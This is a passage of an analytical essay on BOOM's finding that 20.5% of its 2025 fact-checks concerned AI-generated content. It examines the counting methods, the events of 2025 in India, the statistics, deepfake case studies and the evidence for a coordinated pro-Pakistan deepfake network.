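# BOOM's finding that 20.5% of the content it debunked in 2025 was AI-generated

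## BOOM, its report and the events of 2025 in India

BOOM is a fact-checking organisation in Mumbai. Its journalists test claims that circulate online and publish a verdict on each, and every year BOOM counts its fact-checks by subject. On 29 January 2026 it published its count for 2025, in which 219 of 1,067 fact-checks dealt with AI-generated content, meaning images, video, audio or text that a generative AI model had made or substantially altered. That is 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. Chowdhury (2026) concluded from the rise, in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, that AI-made media had become a main instrument of influence. Whether 219 articles can support such a broad conclusion depends on what BOOM counts and on what was happening in India in 2025.

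### The organisation and its database

BOOM began in 2014 as an investigative journalism venture and turned to full-time fact-checking in November 2016, according to its 2023 application to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). The IFCN, based at the Poynter Institute in the United States, certifies fact-checkers. Kaur, who assessed the application, found that BOOM complied with the network's rules. BOOM then had a newsroom of 30 and belonged to a for-profit company, Outcue Media. Kaur noted two sources that each supplied more than 5% of its revenue, the social media companies Facebook and Mohalla Tech, the Indian firm behind ShareChat.

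India has more certified fact-checking organisations than any other country, according to AFP's *India fact-checkers face threats, jail in misinformation fight* (2022). BOOM is one of the oldest. Its *Methodology* says it was among the first two in India to win the IFCN's certificate, and it publishes in English, Hindi and Bengali. According to *Karen Rebelo*, the Reuters Institute's profile of BOOM's deputy editor, she was the first to report on AI-cloned voices in the 2023 Madhya Pradesh state election, and then brought in academics and start-ups to help detect deepfakes during the 2024 national election. So BOOM probably entered 2025 more interested in AI fakes, and better equipped to prove them, than an average newsroom.

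BOOM's annual figures come from a database of all its fact-checks, which it has kept since 2021, according to Nidhi Jacob in *Muslims Top Target Of Mis/Disinformation For Third Year In A Row*. For each fact-check, staff code the nature of the claim, the medium, the target, the sentiment towards that target, the theme, the apparent purpose and the type of falsehood. On its research desk's page, BOOM says it uses these codes to track which groups false stories target and which topics attract them. The 20.5% figure is a by-product of this work.

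Each entry in the database is a published article. BOOM excluded translations from its 2023 and 2024 counts, so an English fact-check republished in Hindi counted once. However, an old hoax that resurfaces can get a second article. Chowdhury and Imam (2022), in *Muslims Were Biggest Target Of Fake News In 2021*, found that 93 of the 801 fact-checks from 2021 dealt with revived claims. BOOM (2023) stated that each fact-check from 2022 dealt with a different false claim.

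### What BOOM checks

A fact-check, which BOOM also calls a debunk, starts from something people are already sharing. The journalists trace where it came from, look for evidence for and against it, and write up their findings so that readers can follow the steps. In May 2025, for example, a video was shared with the claim that it showed damage from an Indian strike on Nur Khan, a Pakistani airbase. The journalists noticed the word "Sudan" on the tail of a plane, along with "Tarco", the name of a Sudanese airline. The footage came from Khartoum's international airport, as BOOM (2025) explained in its report on May.

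The Khartoum video is an example of recycled footage, which is genuine images or video that someone presents as showing a current event, even though the material is old or unrelated. Producing it requires a new caption but no technical skill.

Edited footage is genuine material cut or altered with ordinary tools. In January 2025 the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, posted a clip of its rival Arvind Kejriwal saying that cleaning the Yamuna river would not win him votes, and presented it as proof of his cynicism. In its report for that month, BOOM (2025) showed that the clip was cropped, and that in the full video Kejriwal was describing his efforts to clean the river even though they would not win him votes.

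A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. One that went viral in May 2025 showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, admitting defeat to India.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. During the 2024 election campaign, people shared a recording of a phone call in which the politician Swati Maliwal seemed to tell the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee about an assault on her. BOOM's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025) reports that no such conversation took place. The journalists established this by running the audio through two detection tools, which estimate how likely it is that AI made a file.

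BOOM uses the term "AI slop" for low-quality, mass-produced AI content made to attract engagement. Examples from early 2025 include pictures of Elon Musk and several professional wrestlers at a Hindu festival, and a video of a 120-foot snake supposedly seen at the same event. The celebrity pictures carried the watermark of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

The 219 items include only AI-generated content, not recycled footage or clips that were merely cropped. The AI labels overlap. For example, a January 2025 video in which the singer Taylor Swift appeared to call the Los Angeles wildfires "divine retribution" was a deepfake that included a voice clone. Somebody had probably cloned her voice and altered her lips to match. Some AI-generated items fit none of the labels well. Kejriwal's Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) posted an AI-made tour of a palace and presented it as a new residence for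 Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The video shows no real person and imitates no voice, and it was made to campaign rather than to attract clicks.

### The events behind the numbers

Fact-checkers work on what people are talking about, so the year's news shapes the year's count. Three subjects matter most here.

The Maha Kumbh Mela is a Hindu festival at Prayagraj, in northern India, where pilgrims bathe at the meeting of the Ganges and the Yamuna to be absolved of their sins. It ran for six weeks from 13 January 2025 and drew 663 million people, according to Reuters' *Indians throng last day of Maha Kumbh festival that drew 663 million* (2025). On 29 January a crowd crush there killed at least 30 people. Of the 89 fact-checks BOOM published in January, 22 were about the festival, and seven of those concerned AI-made images of celebrities among the pilgrims. Across all subjects, BOOM published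 21 AI-related fact-checks that month, its highest monthly figure at that time.

The second subject was a short war between India and Pakistan. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a town in Indian-controlled Kashmir, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied the allegation. On 7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of air strikes on what it called "terrorist infrastructure" in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir (quoted in Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan*, 2025). The two countries exchanged strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

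Of the 101 fact-checks that BOOM published in May, 69 concerned the conflict. Old or unrelated material accounted for 64.4% of the month's total. Only 13 fact-checks, or about 13%, were AI-related, compared with 20.5% for the whole year. The conflict did add to the AI count, but mostly later. Chowdhury counted 45 fact-checks on deepfakes of prominent Indians, including generals, ministers and news anchors, and wrote that much of this material followed the operation. Since May had only 13 AI-related fact-checks in total, at least 32 of the 45 must date from other months. People continued to make deepfakes of Indian commanders "admitting" to losses after the fighting had stopped.

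The capital territory of Delhi elected its legislative assembly in February 2025, and Bihar, a populous state in the east, elected its own in November. Together the two campaigns were BOOM's leading topic of the year, with 109 fact-checks, 77 on Bihar and 32 on Delhi. AI played a visible but smaller part in them. In Bihar, 16 fact-checks dealt with stories of "vote theft" and nine with deepfakes of political leaders. In Delhi, much of the false material was genuine footage that had been doctored, or forged letters and pamphlets, including one that falsely showed Kejriwal seeking special benefits for Muslims.

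### BOOM's conclusion and the three claims in it

Chowdhury ends the annual report by arguing that synthetic media has "graduated from a novelty to a primary instrument of influence", but adds that the targets and stories had hardly changed. Muslims were the most frequent target of false claims for the fifth year running, and elections remained a favourite subject.

The evidence for the judgement is the doubling in BOOM's own count, and Chowdhury moves from that count to "influence" in a single sentence. Readers could draw any of three conclusions from that sentence, and the count supports some much better than others.

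One belief is that about a fifth of the fact-checks BOOM published in 2025 dealt with AI-generated content, up from about a twelfth the year before. This describes only BOOM's own articles, so it holds as long as staff recognised AI-generated items correctly and coded them the same way in both years, regardless of what happened on Indian social media.

The 20.5% is a share of the content BOOM debunked. BOOM did not measure prevalence, which is the share of a defined body of content, or of views of it, that has a given property. The report's headline describes AI disinformation as going "mainstream", and many people who read that next to the figure will conclude that AI produced a fifth of the false content in India, or even a fifth of everything people saw. BOOM's journalists choose what to check, partly by how newsworthy or harmful a claim looks, and this can distort the result (a selection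 effect). They also have many false claims to choose from. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) that he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May. BOOM's newsroom published 69 fact-checks on the conflict in all of May.

BOOM's count also ignores how many people saw each item. Several Indian news outlets, including Aaj Tak and ABP News, broadcast old footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza as if it showed India bombing Pakistan. That adds one to BOOM's total, as does a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi at the Kumbh. The doubling is still some evidence that AI fakes became more common in India, and it would be surprising if they had not. But BOOM's figures would also have risen if readers had sent in more AI items, or if editors had found them more interesting than mislabelled videos.

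The last belief, that AI-made content influences people, is the one Chowdhury states. The count is least useful here because it doesn't show who believed the debunked items. By Chowdhury's definition, the makers of slop want engagement, and slop accounts for 78 of the 219 AI-generated items. More than a third of the AI total was therefore not meant to persuade anyone of anything in particular, although a fake tiger attack can still frighten people. BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, told the Reuters Institute that deepfakes cause confusion because many people still do not know about them. That is plausible, and Jacob sees more of the material than most people do, but the claim is based on impression rather than measurement.

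"Primary" also implies a comparison with other ways of misleading people, and false television reports were a major one in 2025. On 9 May the Hindi news channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Other channels reported that India was invading Karachi. These reports were false, and reports like them can be made without generative AI. AI fakes would count as "primary" only if they reached as many people as such broadcasts do, or persuaded the people they reached about as well.

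## BOOM's yearly counts from 2023 to 2025

BOOM has published AI totals for three years. The last column below gives the AI share, which is the fraction of each year's fact-checks that were about AI-generated content.

| Year | All fact-checks | AI-related | All others | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,190 | 97 | 1,093 | 8.2% (calculated) |
| 2024 | 1,291 | 108 | 1,183 | 8.37% (published as 8.35%) |
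| 2025 | 1,067 | 219 | 848 | 20.5% |

BOOM did not publish a share for 2023, so the 8.2% comes from dividing the 97 AI items by the total of 1,190. Jacob gave the total in the report for 2023 but did not count the AI items there. The 97 comes from the report for 2024, where BOOM used it as a comparison. Staff may have counted those items at the time or later.

The published 2024 share of 8.35% is slightly off, since 108 of 1,291 is 8.37%. It would fit a total of 1,293 or 1,294. A difference of two or three articles is too small to matter, but these are a newsroom's working tallies and some of the arithmetic is inexact. In the 2023 report, for instance, Jacob put 305 political fact-checks at 28.2% of the total, but 305 of 1,190 is 25.6%.

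Between 2023 and 2024, AI items rose by 11% and BOOM's total fact-checks rose by 8%, so the AI share grew by only about 0.2 percentage points. At the time, BOOM called this "a significant rise". A year later, after BOOM had counted 219 AI items in 2025, Chowdhury wrote that the earlier number had risen "marginally", which is more accurate. Almost all of the increase in the share came in 2025.

### More AI items, and fewer of everything else

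From 2024 to 2025, the number of AI items rose by 103%, while their share of BOOM's fact-checks rose by 145%. The share grew faster because BOOM's total fell from 1,291 fact-checks to 1,067. That drop alone would have raised the share by 21%, which combines with the increase in AI items to give the 145% rise (2.03 × 1.21 ≈ 2.45).

The total shrank only because the number of other debunks fell 28%, from 1,183 to 848. If that number had stayed at 1,183, the 219 AI items would have made up 15.6% of the total. The AI share would still have risen to 11.3% if BOOM had again published only 108 AI items while the others fell to 848.

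The AI-generated share rose 12.2 percentage points from 2024 to 2025. Growth in AI items accounts for 7.3 of those points if other debunks are held at their 2024 level, and 9.2 if they are held at their 2025 level. So roughly two-thirds of the rise came from more AI items and one-third from fewer other debunks.

Chowdhury does not mention the drop in output, but the election calendar may well explain it. India held a general election between April and June 2024. BOOM published 307 fact-checks on it and another 40 on state elections later that year. In 2025 it published 109 on the Delhi and Bihar elections. Election fact-checks therefore fell by 238, while the total fell by 224. Fact-checks on all other subjects rose only slightly, from 944 to 958.

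A large election can lower the AI share of fact-checks, even if people make just as many AI fakes, when little of the election material is AI-made. In 2024, only 12 of BOOM's 307 general-election fact-checks, or 4%, were AI-related. The effect was strongest in May, at the height of the campaign. *AI-Generated Scam Ads, Fake Exit Polls Dominate Misinformation In May* (Jacob, 2024) reports that BOOM published 128 fact-checks that month, 101 of them about the election. Jacob counted 13 AI-generated items (12 in another passage), of which only three were about the election. AI thus accounted for 3% of the election fact-checks and 37% (10 of 27) of the others.

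Some of the rise in 2025 might therefore be a return to normal after an election year, but most of it can't be. If the general election is excluded from 2024, and the Bihar election and its nine deepfakes from 2025, the AI share still more than doubles, from 9.8% (96 of 984) to about 21% (about 210 of 990). Bihar may have produced a few more AI items than those nine, which would lower the 2025 figure a little.

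Excluding debunks about those elections, the two yearly totals are nearly equal, and AI items seem to have replaced other debunks. There were about 114 more AI items and 108 fewer others. The totals are consistent with older kinds of fakery becoming rarer, but also with BOOM's journalists passing over more of them to make room for AI fakes.

### Whether the rise could be chance

Any yearly count varies somewhat by luck. A two-proportion test measures how surprising the gap between two shares would be if the underlying rate had been the same in both years. It starts by pooling the years. Together, 2024 and 2025 have 327 AI items among 2,358 fact-checks, a pooled rate *p* of 13.9%. The test then divides the observed gap by the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce:

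$$z = \frac{p_{2025} - p_{2024}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{1291} + \frac{1}{1067}\right)}} = \frac{0.2052 - 0.0837}{0.0143} \approx 8.5$$

Statisticians usually start to doubt that a change is due to chance when *z* passes 2, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. A value of 8.5 would occur by chance less than once in a quadrillion tries. For the change from 2023 to 2024, *z* is only 0.2, so chance could easily explain it.

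The test assumes that each fact-check is independent of the others, but they clearly are not. A single festival led to seven of BOOM's AI-related fact-checks in January 2025, and deepfakes that spread widely tend to be copied. Clustered fact-checks carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the true *z* is lower than 8.5. It would fall to 2 only if every 18 fact-checks carried as much information as one independent fact-check, and BOOM's subjects are far less repetitive than that.

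A more serious limitation is that the test can't identify why the rate changed. The result would be the same 8.5 whether AI fakes had multiplied on Indian social media or BOOM had only become more eager to debunk them, better at detecting them or looser in its definition of "AI-related".

### The months of 2025

BOOM published monthly counts for the first half of 2025. Subtracting them from the annual totals gives the second half.

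| Period | All fact-checks | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |
| February | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| March | 89 | 10 | 11.2% |
| April | 99 | 6 | 6.1% |
| May | 101 | 13 | 12.9% |
| June | 92 | 15 | 16.3% |
| January–June | 564 | 73 | 12.9% |
| July–December (by subtraction) | 503 | 146 | 29.0% |

BOOM's *January 2025 Marks Sharpest Rise In AI Disinfo In A Single Month* (2025) reports 21 AI items in January, exceeding the previous monthly record of 13. More than half were about two events, the Kumbh festival (seven) and the Los Angeles wildfires (five). In February the count fell to eight, half of them about the Kumbh. BOOM's *Nagpur Communal Violence Dominates False Claims in March* (2025) reports ten AI items on more varied subjects, including investment scams, a cricket tournament and an earthquake in Myanmar.

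The number of AI items was lowest in April, the month of the Pahalgam attack, when BOOM's *Pahalgam Attack Triggers Surge in Disinformation In April* (2025) counted six. One of the fakes altered a real photograph of a naval officer's widow beside her husband's body, adding tears and what looked like a pool of blood. But most people who wanted a dramatic picture of the attack reused an existing one. Old or unrelated material featured in 63% of April's fact-checks and about the same share in May, the month of the war with Pakistan. The share was between 34% and 44% in the three months before the attack, although BOOM's wording for those months covers only videos.

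BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) lists 13 AI items for May, still more than double April's count, so the war did bring more AI fakes.

Wars also allow a fairer comparison over time, because they tend to attract similar kinds of fakery. In late 2023 BOOM studied 100 false claims about the war between Israel and Hamas, of which four used video made entirely with AI and two used deepfakes. In June 2025 Israel and Iran exchanged strikes for 12 days, and BOOM published 32 fact-checks on that conflict. Nearly half of the month's 15 AI items were about it, according to BOOM's *Iran-Israel Conflict Drives Misinformation Surge In June 2025* (2025). The AI share was therefore about seven of 32, or a little over a fifth, compared with 6% in the earlier war. Seven is a small number, and the 2023 figures may leave out still images. Still, the AI share seems to have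 risen considerably between two conflicts in the same region, and a change in the mix of subjects cannot easily explain that rise.

The largest increase came in the second half of 2025, when BOOM published exactly twice as many AI items as in the first half and 27% fewer other items. It averaged 24 AI items a month in those six months, so at least one month must have exceeded January's record.

The yearly comparison hides this timing. In late 2024 the AI share was already above that year's average. BOOM (2024) counted 11 AI items among October's 96 fact-checks, and BOOM's *November Was Rife With Misinformation About Maharashtra Elections, 2024 US Elections* (2024) reported 12 among 91. The combined share is 12.3%, almost the same as the 12.9% for January to June 2025. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the first half of 2025 continued the level of late 2024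 and that the jump came afterwards. The 20.5% averages two very different halves of 2025, and by the end of the year AI items were probably closer to 30% of BOOM's output than to 20%.

Total output had also fallen before 2025. BOOM published 128 fact-checks in May 2024 and 119 in July, but fewer than 100 in both October and November. Monthly totals stayed between 89 and 101 in the first half of 2025, even during the war. This fits the explanation that the general election had inflated the 2024 total, but the election does not explain the further drop after June 2025, to an average of 84 a month.

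The second half of 2025 had the steepest rise, but the least detail is available for it. BOOM seems to have stopped its monthly reports after June 2025. In early June 2026, its research page listed the annual report directly above the one for June 2025. Chowdhury does not break the year down by month either, so it is unclear whether the 146 AI items built up steadily or came in a few bursts, for instance around the Bihar election in November.

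### Whether BOOM counted the same way each year

Chowdhury does not say whether the 2025 total leaves out translated stories, as the totals for 2023 and 2024 do. If it includes them, output would have fallen by more than 17%, and the AI share could be too high or too low, depending on which stories BOOM translated most.

BOOM almost certainly used the same unit in its monthly and annual counts, so the monthly figures can be subtracted from the annual ones. It described its February and March totals as "original" fact-checks. If the annual count had included translations, its figures should be well above the monthly sums, but they are almost the same. BOOM published 12 fact-checks on the Delhi election in January and 19 in February, a total of 31, and Chowdhury gives 32 for the whole year. It published seven AI-related fact-checks on the Kumbh in January and four in February, and Chowdhury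 gives 11 for the year.

The Kumbh figures also suggest that, at least for the Kumbh, staff did not relabel older items as AI-generated when they prepared the annual report. Relabelling would have raised the annual AI total but not the monthly counts, making the AI count for the second half of the year look too high.

The February and March reports cover Tamil as well as English, Hindi and Bengali, while the annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not mention Tamil. An extra language can only add fact-checks, so it cannot explain the lower total in 2025.

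The counts still contain small errors. In the June report, the AI items by type add up to 16, not 15. In the January report, BOOM counted four AI items about the Kumbh in one place and seven in another, and only seven fits the annual figure. Errors of this size have little effect, since even if all six monthly AI counts for the second half were wrong by one in the same direction, the share for that half would still lie between 27.8% and 30.2%.

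As of early June 2026, BOOM's research page had no count for any part of the year. The closest substitute is a review of that spring's state elections by Rizwan (2026), in *Assembly Polls 2026*, which describes the use of AI-generated content "at scale". Its figures on the volume of AI posts come from an outside study of the campaign in the north-eastern state of Assam, and Rizwan does not say how many fact-checks BOOM published on the elections or how many of those involved AI. BOOM's own data therefore do not yet show whether the high level of late 2025 continued.

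## What the AI-generated items were

Chowdhury classes just over half of the 2025 AI-generated items as either AI slop (78) or deepfakes of prominent Indians (45), and treats the deepfakes as one coordinated campaign.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| AI slop: celebrities and miracles at the Maha Kumbh | 11 |
| AI slop: animals and natural disasters | 14 |
| AI slop: everything else | 53 |
| Deepfakes of prominent Indians: military leaders | 22 |
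| Deepfakes of prominent Indians: politicians, news anchors and others | 23 |
| In neither group, if the two do not overlap | 96 |
| Total | 219 |

The figures of 53, 23 and 96 come from subtraction. Chowdhury writes that the use of AI "bifurcated into two distinct categories". If the categories are distinct, 44% of the items belong to neither.

The nine deepfakes of politicians in the Bihar election are probably among those 96, though some may also belong to the campaign. For instance, BOOM's *AI Clips Claim Indian Anchors Reported Bihar NDA Leaders Backed Pakistan’s PTI* covers fake news reports that fit both subjects equally well. Judging by BOOM's individual fact-checks, the rest of the 96 include deepfakes of Pakistani leaders, fakes about foreign wars, investment scams and videos that Indian parties made for their own campaigns. Chowdhury gives no subject for most of the 96 or for 53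 of the slop items, which together make up about two-thirds of the AI total.

Calling something slop also means guessing why someone made it. The purpose codes in the database don't distinguish clickbait about a tiger from a fake general, because in May 2025 BOOM gave 99% of its fact-checks the same code, "sensationalist". Staff must have identified the slop in some other way, which Chowdhury doesn't explain. Some motives fit neither group. A boy in Lucknow admitted using AI to make pictures of a leopard, which looks more like a prank than a bid for engagement. BOOM's *What's in a Click* reports that six or seven such images kept forest teams up all night.

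### Four fakes and the people who spread them

The Kumbh pictures were among the simplest fakes. In early February 2025, people shared two images of the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan at the festival with the American wrestlers Ronda Rousey and Roman Reigns. The caption gave only the celebrities' names and the place. Das (2025), in *AI Photos Viral As Shah Rukh Khan With WWE Wrestlers*, found no credible report of such a visit, and a detection tool rated both images as probably AI-made. Das attributes the posts only to "social media users". Chowdhury suggests that pictures like these were meant to make the festival look more important, but they would also have attracted clicks from the celebrities' fans.

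The deepfakes of military leaders took more work. On 25 July 2025, General Anil Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff, spoke at a seminar in New Delhi. Within four days, users of X and Facebook were sharing a version in which he appeared to admit that India had lost seven jets to Pakistan and had asked for the ceasefire. Chowdhury (2025), in *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan*, compared this version with a news agency's live stream, which did not contain the admissions. Somebody had inserted them between genuine passages, which made up much of the video. At one point in the altered version, the podium shifts and a microphone floats in mid-air.

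The fake video built on a real statement by Chauhan, who had acknowledged in early June that India lost jets in the conflict but rejected Pakistan's claim to have shot down six. A viewer who remembered that he had acknowledged losses had less reason to doubt the video.

The heads of the air force and navy were also faked on video. *Video Of IAF Chief Admitting To Loss Of 6 Indian Jets* (Das, 2025) debunked a fake based on a speech that Air Chief Marshal AP Singh had given two days earlier. Later that month, *Video Of Indian Navy Chief Blaming Govt For Op Sindoor* (Das, 2025) debunked a clip in which Admiral Dinesh Tripathi seemed to blame the government for the air force's losses. Tripathi had given the real speech three days before. Whoever made these videos was following the commanders' public appearances closely.

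In an October 2025 video about the Bihar election, strangers tell the Bollywood star Manoj Bajpayee that Tejashwi Yadav will form the state's next government on 14 November, the day of the count, and Bajpayee agrees. Yadav led the campaign of the opposition Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD). The footage came from a 2023 Amazon Prime advertisement in which the strangers recommend shows. Alphonso (2025), in *Video Of Manoj Bajpayee Endorsing RJD Is Edited With AI*, found that someone had replaced the dialogue with AI-generated audio. The Indian fact-checker Alt News showed that Yadav's campaign images had also been added to the footage.

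A parody account of Yadav posted the video, and Newschecker, another Indian fact-checker, found it on several accounts that support the RJD. Bajpayee denied any link to a political party. The video may have started as a joke, since it had a small "spoof" label at the bottom of the frame, but viewers could easily miss the label.

On 18 December 2025, a mob in Bangladesh killed Dipu Chandra Das, a Hindu garment worker, over an allegation of blasphemy, and burned his body. On 24 December, a creator posted a labelled AI-generated video on Instagram in which a young man in front of burning shops says in Hindi that "they" will finish people off just as they did Das. Kumar (2025) reports in *AI Video Peddled As Man Appealing To Save Hindus In Bangladesh* that a verified user shared the video on X without the label, as a real plea for help from a Bangladeshi Hindu.

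The killing was real, but the scene in the video was invented. Alt News traced the video's creator to the Indian state of Rajasthan and found that he had said on Instagram that he made it with AI. He told Alt News that he was spreading the voice of the people of Bangladesh and did not consider that a crime. Accounts on X presented the video as genuine. One was The Jaipur Dialogues, which Alt News describes as a regular source of pro-BJP propaganda. Its post drew more than 170,000 views and the Instagram original drew 4 million, according to Munmun's *AI video spreads claiming Hindu youth in Bangladesh begging for life*, published by the Bangladeshi fact-checker Dismislab.

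This video is hard to place in BOOM's scheme. It shows no prominent person, so it is not part of the deepfake campaign. The creator's page has plenty of similar AI clips, including one with the Titanic sinking behind him, so the video looks like slop made to get clicks. But the people who reposted it on X were making a political point, so it could also count as propaganda.

### Evidence that the deepfake campaign was coordinated

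In December 2025, Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury argued in *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* that many of the deepfakes of Indian officials came from a single influence operation. Four accounts appeared repeatedly in debunks by BOOM and other Indian fact-checkers. Other accounts that posted in support of Pakistan's army and governing party spread the same material. At least three accounts posed as Indians, with the national flag and political slogans on their profiles, but X listed their location as Pakistan. Some accounts deleted posts when fact-checkers exposed them, and a few central ones regularly wiped their history.

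Pamposh Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a group that examines suspected AI fakes for Indian fact-checkers, told BOOM that some of the cloned voices in the deepfakes used Urdu words. Urdu is Pakistan's national language, but millions of Indians also speak it, so the words are weak evidence that the clips came from Pakistan. In several clips, the voice mispronounced the name of Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar.

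The location labels are better evidence, though less reliable than they look. X had introduced them worldwide only nine days before BOOM's article appeared. X warned that travel or a temporary move can affect the label (Axios, 2025), and its head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged that the location was wrong for some profiles, Social Media Today reported. At the end of December, *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025* (Alam, 2025) listed 13 accounts from an investigation by NewsMeter, a fact-checker in Hyderabad. The list gives the location as Pakistan for five, "South Asia" for three, the United States for three, India for one and unknown for one.

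X now placed two of BOOM's four main accounts in the United States. Alam had earlier seen them listed under South Asia and suspects that their owners used VPNs, which route a connection through another country. One of the two was also linked to Pakistan's version of the App Store. That is probably stronger evidence of the owner's location than X's label, because a VPN alone doesn't normally change which national store a person uses.

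It is also unclear how closely these people worked together. A crowd of Pakistani nationalists who follow and copy one another could produce much of what BOOM describes. *Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025), an analysis of the fakes that followed the Pahalgam attack, attributes them to "loosely networked ideological actors". Posting times would help to distinguish such a crowd from a planned operation, which should post in bursts too tight to be spontaneous. Rebelo and colleagues mention "synchronised activity" but give no times. They note that X has restricted the tools researchers once used to collect such data.

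BOOM's staff found the network by gathering posts they had already debunked and then noticing the pattern, according to BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*. Accounts selected for posting deepfakes of Indian commanders will resemble one another. Alam's investigation reached the same top accounts, but this is only limited confirmation because Indian fact-checkers watch the same viral posts and read each other's work.

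The false Indian identities and the network's persistence are harder to explain as ordinary enthusiasm. Alphonso (2026), in *How Pro-Pak X Handles Used AI-Driven Deepfakes To Exploit CJP Protests*, tied the network to at least 20 more deepfakes in July 2026, about protests in Delhi over alleged exam paper leaks. Some showed military or police officers attacking the protesters, while others showed officers siding with them or resigning over the police crackdown. People with a sincere view of the protests would be unlikely to spread both kinds.

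The evidence makes it likely that a group of accounts, many run from Pakistan, worked together to some degree. It doesn't show that Pakistan's government or army directed them. Rebelo and colleagues write that it is "not clear who is behind this campaign". India's government blamed only "some pro-Pakistani accounts" for one fake of General Chauhan, according to The Statesman. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, used similar words about a fake of another Indian general in *Viral video of Indian deputy COAS criticising politicisation of military is doctored* (2025). Dawn has no obvious reason to exaggerate Pakistani involvement, so its description of the accounts' sympathies is fairly convincing.

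The 45 deepfakes may not all have come from this group. Das (2025), in *Video Of Navy Chief Slamming IAF Over Operation Sindoor Is A Deepfake*, attributed a December video to the group, but neither Rebelo and colleagues nor Alam had named the account that posted it. BOOM may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have judged by the video's subject and style. If staff routinely relied on subject and style, the 45 could include imitations by people with no connection to the group.

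The group of deepfakes of prominent Indians also leaves out fakes of Pakistani figures. One that BOOM debunked was an AI-made video during the May conflict that showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets (Global Voices, 2025).

### From scams to generals

Money was a more visible motive in 2024. BOOM divided that year's 108 AI items into 41 voice clones, 39 images and 28 deepfakes. The most common subject was investment scams, with 14 items, followed by health scams and the national election with 12 each. The two kinds of scam made up nearly a quarter of the AI items. In one scam, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, appeared to announce a government partnership with a cryptocurrency platform. In others, Bollywood stars seemed to recommend diabetes pills.

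Most of the health scams were sponsored videos on Facebook. Scammers cropped real footage of a celebrity and laid a cloned voice over it. A year later, people used much the same method on India's generals. Of 32 cases Alam examined after Operation Sindoor, 26 combined real footage with synthetic audio. The campaign could therefore use existing technology with new scripts and recent speeches. There were plenty of speeches to use because, as Raina told BOOM, the commanders spoke in public far more often after the operation than before it.

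Chowdhury gives no scam figure for 2025. BOOM now has a section called ScamCheck, but its articles suggest that scam debunks still appeared under the ordinary Fact Check heading, so a move to ScamCheck probably doesn't explain the missing figure. *Nirmala Sitharaman AI Voice Clone Used To Promote Fake Investment Platform* (Chakraborty, 2025) appeared under Fact Check in March 2025, as did *Video Of Sitharaman Endorsing ₹80K/Day Investment Scheme Is A Deepfake* (Das, 2026) in February 2026. *When What You See Isn’t Real* (Ghosh, 2025), a ScamCheck article from August 2025, gives general advice on deepfake scams and tests no particular claim.

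BOOM's AI items for March 2025 included investment scams, so the annual total includes at least some scams, probably among the 96 items outside the two main groups. A few articles can't rule out that BOOM moved other scams elsewhere. If the number of scams had stayed at 26, they would make up 12% of the AI items in 2025, half their 2024 share.

There is no breakdown by medium for 2025 either, but the May figures hint at a change. That month's 13 AI items comprised seven videos, three images and three deepfakes, according to BOOM. The 2024 breakdown had no separate category for AI-made videos that were not deepfakes. By 2025 people could generate a whole scene from a written description, and the Rajasthan creator credited one of his clips to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. BOOM's *The Deceptive AI Tracker* lists 102 video claims, 89 voice claims and 56 image claims, which also suggests that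 still images make up a smaller share than before, though it is unclear what period those figures cover.

### AI and recycled footage

In 2024, BOOM still debunked much more old material than AI-generated content. According to BOOM, 526 of that year's fact-checks, or 40.7%, involved old claims passed off as recent, nearly five for every AI item. The ratio was almost the same in May 2025, when 65 fact-checks involved old or unrelated material and 13 involved AI. The May category is a little broader because it includes recent footage from other places.

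Chowdhury gives no full-year figure for recycled material, but the monthly shares give a rough minimum of 92 items from January to March. There were about 62 more in April and 65 in May, bringing the total to about 220, as many as the AI-generated items in all of 2025. Recycled material therefore almost certainly outnumbered AI-generated content that year. The two could have been closer in the second half, when AI's share was much higher, but BOOM has published no figure for recycled material in those months.

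The war partly explains why recycled footage led, because footage of an old conflict looks much like footage of a new one. People shared photographs of a MiG-21 that crashed in 2021 and a MiG-29 that crashed in 2024, claiming they showed two Indian Rafale jets that Pakistan had shot down. The BJP posted a montage of Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase and presented it as Indian strikes on Pakistan. In another case, from BOOM's *Fact-Check* (2025), people shared a video of a Bangladeshi paraglider whom officials had caught at a Pakistani airport as proof that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot.

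Old footage can show wreckage or an explosion, but it can't show the head of India's air force conceding the loss of six jets. A voice clone can fake that admission, which would otherwise require an invented quotation or a forged letter. The network that Rebelo and colleagues described used both alongside its deepfakes. AI may therefore be replacing forged statements more than recycled footage. That would explain how deepfakes could multiply after the war even though old video had dominated the misinformation during it.

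### Whether the targets stayed the same

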